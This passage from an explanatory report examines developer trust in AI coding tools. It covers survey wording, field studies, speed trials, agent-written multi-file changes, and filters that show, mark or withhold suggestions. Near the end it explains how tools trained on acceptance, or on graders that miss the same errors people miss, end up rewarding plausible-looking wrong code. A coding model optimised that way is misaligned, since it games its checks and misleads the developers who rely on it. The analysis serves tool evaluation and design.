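| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
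| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, and called this "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% figure combines the four answers that begin with "I trust it".

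The two percentages measure different things. A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong, and therefore tests all of it, would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer would naturally choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which counts as trust. This raises the total even though the developer's opinion has not changed.

Within the 87%, 92% chose an answer with a condition or an exception. It would be just as wrong to count only the 6.6% who also trust AI with important decisions and conclude from the same data that trust fell from 33% to 7%.

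Some of the rise in trust could still be real. If nobody's opinion had changed, at least 73% of the people who distrusted AI in 2025 would have had to choose one of the "I trust it" answers in 2026. That share is high but possible, because half of the answers other than outright distrust let people say they trust AI only for things they can check or that hardly matter. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could show how much of the rise came from the change in wording.

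The earlier figure of 31% does not match the 2025 results page, which puts trust at 33% for all respondents and 31% for developers with more than ten years of work. The 2025 blog post gives 29% and reports a fall from 40% in previous years, but Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that a neutral option introduced in 2025 had redistributed the answers. So the reported fall in 2025 and the reported rise in 2026 both coincided with new answer options.

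Attitudes towards using AI tools changed much less. The share of respondents with a favourable view rose from 60% in 2025 to 62% in 2026, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 20% to 22%. If trust had really almost tripled, favourable views would probably have risen by more than two points.

These results don't update the 66% figure, because trust and favourability don't measure how often people encounter code that is almost right. The figure dates from mid-2025, when the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026.

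Answers to the new trust question show how much trust depends on checking, which the old question could not measure. Respondents also rated how useful AI is for particular kinds of work. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 75% found it useful or very useful for implementation and 73% for debugging and restructuring code, but only 35% for communication. Part of the reason may be that developers can compile and test code but not a message to a colleague, as Ardan Labs, a training company, points out. But 46% neither use AI for communication nor plan to, and if the 35% is a share of a total that includes them, about 65% of the others found it useful.

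### Who answers, and about what

People choose whether to take part in these surveys. Waters (2026) notes in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* that Stack Overflow recruited its 49,009 respondents in 2025 mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users were the most likely to see the invitation.

Developers who answer Stack Overflow's survey may have unusual experiences with AI. In the 2025 survey, about 35% said that some of their visits to the site resulted from AI-related issues. Someone whose assistant always gets the code right has less reason to visit the site and so is less likely to see the survey.

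A large sample does not correct for differences in who chooses to respond. With 31,476 answers, the random error on the 66% is only about half a percentage point. But if people who have encountered near misses were one and a half times as likely to respond as people who have not, a true share of 56% would show up as 66%, however many people answered.

The mix of respondents may also have shifted between the surveys. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents to the 2026 survey answered the question about trust, compared with about two thirds in 2025. Stack Overflow stopped asking whether people are developers by profession, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which had to use a different definition of a professional for that year.

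Okuneva, a marketing manager at Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reports a survey in which 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable". This description is closer to the idea of a deceptive suggestion. In the same survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sonar has an interest in these results, and acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may have raised the 61%. The 96% is also less striking than it sounds, since few developers would fully trust a colleague's code either.

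Even a perfectly representative survey could not replace ratings of individual suggestions. A developer's overall opinion of a tool combines hundreds of suggestions, and the developer may remember the one that wasted an afternoon better than the 50 that worked. Opinions also depend on the task, so a developer who asks only for routine code could rate the same tool very differently from one who asks for help with the hardest bugs.

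A frustrating suggestion can still be useful. The Microsoft engineers who rated failing functions as useful because they looked easy to fix could also have ticked "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration. Stack Overflow did not ask whether such code had helped, so the 66% figure neither contradicts nor confirms the finding that programmers often value wrong code.

### Five days with an unprompted assistant

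Field studies observe developers doing their own work, so they can link opinions to particular events. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of ProAIDE, an assistant that makes suggestions about code quality without being asked. Fifteen professional developers used it in JetBrains' code editor Fleet for five working days, then filled in a questionnaire.

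ProAIDE displayed a notification in three situations: when a request to the AI was unclear, when a developer had just declined an AI edit, and after a commit. Developers could open the suggestion, dismiss the notification or ignore it. They opened 52% of the notifications that followed a commit. They opened only 31% of those that followed a declined edit and dismissed 62%, and one participant compared these to advertising.

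Developers who have just declined an edit apparently seldom want another attempt right away. They dismissed 62% of the notifications offering a second suggestion, though there were only 39 notifications. They also dismissed them before seeing any of the new code, so the figure doesn't measure what they thought of it.

The questionnaire is more informative about the suggestions themselves:

| Statement | Participants who agreed |
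|---|---|
| The suggestions were reliable | 27% (4 of 15) |
| I felt comfortable accepting them | 47% (7 of 15) |
| They helped me finish tasks more easily | 60% (9 of 15) |
| They helped me finish tasks more quickly | 66% (10 of 15) |

At least six participants therefore thought the assistant made them faster but did not call its suggestions reliable. Similarly, most respondents in the 2026 survey found AI useful for writing code, but few trusted it with important decisions.

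In the comments, one developer called the suggestions "sort of helpful" but said that applying them had messed up the file, so they copied the suggested code, undid the changes and pasted the code into the right place by hand. Another had repeated some code because the feature required it, and the assistant had not recognised the reason. A third complained that the assistant had summarised a commit and presented the summary as suggestions. However, one participant learned from a suggestion that loading a file might cause an error, which a guide in the library's documentation had not made clear to them.

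Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to accept or copy suggested code. The average was 45 seconds when ProAIDE had started the conversation and 101 seconds when the developer had. The researchers interpret the shorter time as a sign that the suggestions fitted the developers' thinking better, but it could also mean that the suggestions were simpler or that developers checked them less. For privacy reasons the researchers collected no source code, so nobody knows how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

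### How well developers judge the effect on their speed

Ten of the 15 ProAIDE users believed they had finished tasks more quickly. METR's 2025 trial, mentioned earlier, is a reason to be careful with such beliefs. In that trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI tools, though they had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

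A task that would take an hour without AI took the developers about 71 minutes with it, though they thought it had taken 48.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI. In the example, that is a little over six of the 71 minutes, or slightly more than half of the extra time. Although the developers judged individual suggestions critically, they misjudged how the suggestions together affected their speed.

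One possible reason is that people judge speed by how the work feels. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) cites research on GitHub Copilot in which the share of suggestions people accepted was the usage measure most closely related to how productive they felt. Developers can see progress when they accept a suggestion, but the time they later spend correcting it is spread over the rest of the task. In the paper's own study of 22 developers at the software company SAP, how productive they felt depended on the quality of the AI's output.

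Developers can underestimate the benefit too. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people built a small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot were 56% faster, but participants estimated a smaller gain. That was a short, standard task, whereas METR's developers worked on large projects that they already understood.

METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If these were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated the benefit. The follow-up has no reliable measurement to compare with developers' beliefs, so it can't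 show whether they have become better at judging their own speed.

### Changes written by agents

Developers increasingly judge whole changes made by an agent instead of single suggestions. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a smaller survey on agents, 59% of respondents used them at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey. SecurityBrief's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that the smaller survey had 1,100 respondents and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%.

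In the 2025 survey, 70% of agent users agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on particular tasks, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved their code, and 30% disagreed. These answers are general opinions about agents.

The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from two studies described earlier. Open-source maintainers rejected about half of the agents' patches that had passed their tests, and Google's developers applied 44% of the FlowAgent fixes they opened. Both studies recorded whether people would use a change, but neither included the Ratchet survey's questions about understanding and harm.

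Answers to those questions about one-line fixes may not apply to agents, because a larger change has to be right in more ways. Suppose the shop lowers its minimum order for free delivery from 50 to 40 euros. The minimum appears in four files, one each for the checkout, the invoice, a reminder email and the mobile app. An agent updates the first three and adjusts the tests. Every line it changed is correct and all the tests pass, but a customer with a 45-euro order still sees a delivery charge in the app.

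A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't find this mistake, because it is in a file that the agent left alone.

| What to check | One-line fix | Change to several files |
|---|---|---|
| Is each edit correct? | Read one line | Read every changed line |
| Do the edits fit together? | Rarely a question | Compare the files with one another |
| Is anything missing? | Look at the surrounding code | Search the files that did not change |
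| Do the tests still check the right thing? | The tests are usually the old ones | Compare any changed tests with the requirement |

The number in the second row grows quickly. Two files form one pair that could contradict each other, and ten files form 45. The files in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to know the project well enough to tell which ones are related. The last row matters because an agent that misunderstands the task may write the same misunderstanding into the tests. If it had read "40 euros or more" as "more than 40 euros", it could have written a wrong program and a wrong test that the program passes.

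Small error rates also add up. If each changed file is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a change to n files contains at least one faulty file with probability

1 − pⁿ

If each file has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one faulty file is 2% for one file and 33% for 20. If a reviewer notices 80% of the faulty files, the chance of missing at least one is 0.4% for one file and about 8% for 20. Real mistakes tend to occur together, which would lower the figures for 20 files, but the reviewer's attention probably declines over that many files, which would raise the chance of missing one.

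"Almost right" therefore means something different for an agent's change. Fix B in the free-delivery example had one wrong symbol, and a programmer who saw the problem could correct it immediately. A change with 19 good files and one bad one is also almost right, and most of it may be worth keeping, but someone first has to find the bad file. A single rating for the whole change would hide this, so researchers could instead ask for a rating of each file and record whether the reviewer found the fault.

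Developers seem aware of the difficulty. Before the ProAIDE field study, Kuo and colleagues watched seven developers use an early version of the tool. The developers preferred several small patches to one large edit, which one of them found "too risky to accept all at once". Smaller patches would let a reviewer keep the 19 good files and reject the bad one, but they would not help the reviewer find the limit in the mobile app, because no patch would change it.

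## Deciding when to show, mark or withhold a suggestion

Researchers and companies have tried withholding suggestions that are probably wrong, marking the doubtful parts, and showing suggestions only to the programmers who need them. These filters and marks can save time, but most are trained on records of what programmers accept or edit, which contain little about the mistakes programmers overlook.

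### A rule for showing suggestions

A suggestion is worth showing if the time it can be expected to save is greater than the time it can be expected to cost:

p · b > (1 − p) · (q · c + (1 − q) · d)

Here p is the chance that the suggestion is right, and b is the time a right suggestion saves. If the suggestion is wrong, the programmer notices with probability q and loses c, the time it takes to dismiss it. Otherwise the programmer misses the error and later loses d because of it.

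Suppose a right suggestion saves 5 minutes, dismissing a wrong one takes half a minute, and a missed error wastes an hour. If programmers notice 90% of errors, a wrong suggestion wastes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.45 minutes on average. The tool should show a suggestion only if p, the probability that it is right, is above 6.45 / (5 + 6.45), or about 0.56.

| Errors noticed (q) | Average cost of a wrong suggestion | Show if p is above |
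|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.3 minutes | 0.83 |
| 90% | 6.45 minutes | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1.1 minutes | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.5 minutes | 0.09 |

These times are invented, but they show that whether a tool helps depends heavily on q. A tool that is wrong four times out of five can be worth having if programmers catch 99% of its mistakes, but even one that is right four times out of five does more harm than good if they catch only 60%. Readers recognised about that share of wrong ChatGPT answers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment. The time it takes to dismiss a suggestion matters much less, since doubling it would raise the threshold in the second row only from 0.56 to 0.58.

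A single threshold for a whole tool would be crude, because q and d depend on the code. A programmer sees a button in the wrong colour as soon as the page opens, but might never notice a faulty check on which folders a program can read. The tool should therefore be more certain before suggesting security code than before suggesting a layout.

### Wrong suggestions that are worth repairing

The rule counts every error that a programmer notices as a loss, although the Microsoft engineers rated many failing functions as useful. Suppose that 40% of the wrong suggestions that programmers recognise are worth repairing, and that each of these saves 2 minutes compared with starting from nothing. The other 60% still take half a minute to dismiss. The average cost of a noticed error, c, is then

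0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.5

If the average noticed error saves half a minute and programmers notice 99% of errors, the threshold for p falls from 0.18 to 0.02, so the tool should show nearly everything. If they notice 90%, it only falls from 0.56 to 0.53, because the hour lost to each missed error outweighs the time saved on the noticed ones. The usefulness of imperfect code therefore justifies showing more of it only where programmers catch almost every error.

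Programmers can also misjudge how hard a repair will be, as several Copilot users did when they got stuck on faulty code. If each repair took 10 minutes longer than writing the code from scratch, the threshold at 99% would rise to 0.49. A tool would therefore need to estimate how hard its mistakes are to fix. The combined metric from the Microsoft experiment gives partial credit for code that is close to correct, but it requires a reference solution, which doesn't exist yet when the tool has to decide.

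### Withholding what programmers would reject

Filters usually predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, because tools already record acceptance. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, using 66,329 suggestions (66,239 in the body of the paper) at a large technology company. The suggestions went to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months.

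The filter is a small neural network with 12 inputs. Most cover the past seven days, including how often the developer accepted suggestions and how much time passed between them. Another is the code editor's version. The researchers trained the filter on the earliest 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, where it correctly predicted 97.3% of the developers' decisions.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The published figures imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so a filter that hid everything would have been right about 90% of the time. The company's existing filter was right 57% of the time and a language model given the same inputs 86%, so both did worse than hiding everything. For every 1,000 suggestions, the new filter's results work out roughly as follows:

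| | Developer accepted | Developer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Filter would show | 84 | 14 |
| Filter would hide | 13 | 889 |

Developers would have seen about 98 suggestions instead of 1,000, but they would have missed 13 that they had wanted. If they judged suggestions well, this trade-off is worthwhile.

But the filter uses almost no information about the code. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the surrounding code did not differ meaningfully between accepted and rejected suggestions. The two most valuable inputs were the editor version and the developer's recent acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues use the editor version as a stand-in for the model version. They suspect that developers with newer editors rejected more suggestions because the model did not reflect changes in code libraries. The filter could therefore show a line to one developer and hide the same line from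 another, whether or not it is correct.

The researchers tested the filter only on past decisions, and using it would change the data it depends on. A developer who rejected nearly everything during a bad week would see few suggestions the next week and have little chance to accept any. The tool could avoid this by showing a small random share of suggestions regardless of the filter's predictions. Developers' responses to those suggestions would also show whether the filter had begun to hide good code.

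A more cautious filter hides fewer suggestions. In another test on past decisions, covering 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers, such a filter would have hidden a quarter of the suggestions. Programmers had rejected 95% of those it would have hidden. Part of the filter runs before the model generates a suggestion, which also saves computing.

Tools can also let the programmer decide. In the RealHumanEval experiment, a completion appeared when participants paused for two seconds or pressed a key to request one. Mozannar and colleagues found that participants were three to ten times as likely to accept a completion they had requested. People ask when they want help, so this doesn't mean that the requested code was better. But participants also complained that frequent suggestions interrupted their thinking, and a programmer who requests one at least wants the interruption. InPaFer,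 the patch filter from the debugging experiments, goes further and has programmers answer questions about what the program should do before it removes a patch. It therefore uses knowledge that no acceptance history contains.

### Marking the doubtful parts

If a tool shows a suggestion that may be wrong, it can try to raise q by highlighting the parts that need checking. It could highlight tokens to which the model gave a low probability, but a token can have a low probability simply because there are many good choices. For example, the model might give low probabilities to `is_free`, `free_delivery` and `has_free_shipping` as names for the free-delivery function, although none is wrong. It might also give a high probability to `>` when the correct operator is `>=`.

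Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlighting tokens with a low generation probability with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. They gave 30 employees of a large American technology company three short Python tasks each, with a faulty completion from OpenAI's Codex and a ten-minute limit for every task. Each participant worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens below a probability of 0.694, and once with highlights from an "edit model" that predicted which tokens programmers would change. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which task came with which highlights.

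To build the edit model, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same completions, with six working on each task. The tool highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code, roughly 200 characters across the three tasks.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
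| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Participants were significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with those based on low probability (p = 0.003). The advantage over no highlights was less certain (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, because it cut off 70% of the attempts without highlights or with low-probability highlights, but only 44% of those with the edit model's highlights.

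The edits explain the difference. Participants kept 35% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted, compared with 54% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Highlighting low-probability tokens hardly changed what people did with them (74% kept, compared with 77% without highlights). One participant said these highlights were on "stuff that it had gotten right". The red marks in IBM's translation prototype, which puzzled several engineers, had the same problem.

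Participants rated even the edit model's highlights only neutral for usefulness. The highlights showed where to look but not what was wrong, and one participant did not know whether to "delete it or add something to it". Participants mostly disliked the idea of exact probabilities or a single score for the whole suggestion. Several preferred shading of varying strength, and many wanted an explanation of why the code was in doubt. If a suggestion needed a lot of highlights, they would rather not see it.

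Highlights could also make people less careful with the code that isn't highlighted. One participant said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". The experiment shows little sign of this overall. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that participants kept about 87% of the unhighlighted tokens, the same share as when those tokens appeared in code with no highlights.

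In a more worrying task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and the completion added a zero to every result. The edit model highlighted the zero, and deleting it was enough to pass all the unit tests. But the completion also failed to handle a special case that the tests did not cover. Three of the nine participants with the edit model's highlights submitted a program with this gap, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of 11 with none. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made the mistake more likely. However, the three with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for low-probability highlights and 7.5 for none.

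Highlighting can't mark code that is missing, or a file that an agent left out of its change, as in the example where the mobile app still charges for delivery. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something may be missing, but the tool would still have to detect the gap.

The edit model was also tested in a best case, since it was trained on edits from people who had corrected exactly the same code. A general version would have to learn from many users' edits to different code. The researchers point out that such edits show only the errors that people catch. The model's highlights can therefore help a programmer find errors that others have caught before, but if most programmers overlook a deceptive error, the model learns that the faulty line needs no change and leaves it unmarked.

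### Showing a suggestion to the right person

On a team, a suggestion can take up several people's time, though it may save time for only one of them. Meta found this when it added AI-written fixes to code review, where colleagues comment on a change before it becomes part of the product. For example, if a reviewer asks the author to check that a value exists before using it, Meta's tool writes a patch that adds the check.

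*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials with patches from GPT-4o. In the first, which ran for five weeks in late 2024, both the code's author and the reviewers saw the patch. In the second, the tool collapsed the patch for reviewers, who could still open it. In both trials, the comparison group had no AI patches.

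| Change compared with no AI patches | Everyone sees the patch | Collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting for or under review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time until the change was closed | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

(The text of the paper gives the increase in viewing time in the first trial as 5.5%.)

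Reviewers told the company that they felt obliged to check any AI patch before approving a change, which took time even when they neither accepted nor rejected the patch. They got almost none of the benefit, because writing the fix is the author's job. Authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw, so reviewers who checked every patch would have read about five for each one that authors used.

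Collapsing the patches did not make authors use them less. They applied patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second. Meta therefore kept the new design and later replaced GPT-4o with its own models, which raised the share to 19.7%.

Collapsing the patches probably helped, but the second trial does not rule out that part of the slowdown remained. If the p-values come from the usual test, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −4% to +5% for time in review and from about −4% to +7% for viewing time.

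The tool shows a patch if it passes the automatic checks, including the tests, or if a reviewer approves it. A wrong patch that passes those checks is therefore likely to look correct, and the reviewer who wrote the comment is well placed to notice that it does not do what the comment asked. If reviewers examine the author's next version anyway, they can still catch the error there, and they no longer spend time on patches that nobody uses. But the trials measured only speed, and Maddila and colleagues do not report how many wrong patches ended up in the product under either design.

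In Google's comparable system, by contrast, reviewers see and approve each fix before the author does, according to the Meta researchers. This extra check could be worthwhile if authors tend to apply fixes without much thought. Google has reported how often reviewers and authors accept the fixes, but not how much time reviewers spend on them.

### Why acceptance is a weak target

Acceptance is easy to record and reflects how programmers feel about a tool. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub researchers, matched 2,047 survey responses from GitHub Copilot users to usage data. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot".

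Acceptance rate predicted people's self-reported productivity better than any other usage measure, but the correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. The survey did not measure actual productivity. In RealHumanEval, programmers accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b less often than from CodeLlama-7b, but they tended to work faster with CodeLlama-34b.

Acceptance also depends on who is programming. Copilot users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues found that a person's usual hours explained this difference better than the actual time of day, so people who often program at weekends seem to accept more suggestions in general. Jiang and colleagues' filter used similar differences between developers.

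A company can raise the acceptance rate without improving the code. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the programmer accepts the first. If programmers accept 25 of 100 whole suggestions, they would now accept 25 of 100 first halves and then all 25 second halves. The rate would rise from 25% to 40% (50 of 125), with the same code in the file.

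Filtering has a similar effect. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its completion model on users' reactions and reported 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same amount of programming, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions, but the higher rate does not mean that they got more help.

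GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Retention rates can reveal some mistakes that acceptance rates don't, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it more closely and then delete it. In Ziegler and colleagues' data, only 46% of a typical user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes, though 76% were still mostly intact. In RealHumanEval, accepted code from CodeLlama-34b survived the first minute more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, so retention matched programmers' measured speeds better than acceptance did.

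Copilot users whose accepted code more often survived unchanged for ten minutes did not feel more productive (the correlation was zero). Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that acceptance correlated better with perceived productivity than retention did. They suggest that a template to tinker with can be more useful than a correct but obvious line, although the survey did not ask about wrong suggestions.

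Neither measure handles deceptive suggestions well. An unnoticed error counts as accepted code, and as retained code until someone finds it. A programmer may also reject a nearly correct suggestion but type in the useful part by hand, and neither measure records that benefit. Google's developers sometimes did this with FlowAgent's fixes. Meta's tool counts patches that authors paste in themselves, but only exact copies at the expected lines, so it misses any they have moved or reworked.

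A filter that learns from acceptance would therefore put deceptive suggestions in the same group as correct ones, and useful near misses in the same group as nonsense. Suppose that a tool makes 100 suggestions:

| Suggestion | Number | Programmer's response | Minutes saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | Accepts | 150 |
| Near miss | 20 | Rejects, but reuses the idea | 40 |
| Deceptive | 2 | Accepts | −120 |
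| Useless | 48 | Rejects | −24 |

In this invented example, the tool saves 46 minutes without a filter, and programmers accept 32% of its suggestions. A filter that predicted acceptance perfectly would show only the correct and deceptive suggestions, which would raise the acceptance rate to 100% but reduce the time saved to 30 minutes. Hiding just the two deceptive suggestions would raise the time saved to 166 minutes and lower the acceptance rate slightly, to 31%. The acceptance filter would increase the time saved if the tool produced more nonsense and fewer near misses, but it would still show the deceptive suggestions, which do the most damage.

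Developers of these tools can use other targets. GitHub has trained its edit suggestions with an automatic grader that scores the quality of each suggestion. A grader can give credit for a nearly correct suggestion and penalise an error that users would accept, if it detects the error. If the grader misses the same errors that programmers miss, training will reward those errors.

To check for this, a company could give experts enough time to thoroughly test a random sample of accepted suggestions. In the example, 2 of the 32 accepted suggestions, or about 6%, are deceptive. A sample of 400 accepted suggestions from such a tool would contain about 25 deceptive ones, enough to estimate their share at between 4% and 9%. The company could also sample rejected suggestions to estimate how many errors programmers notice and how many near misses an acceptance filter would hide.
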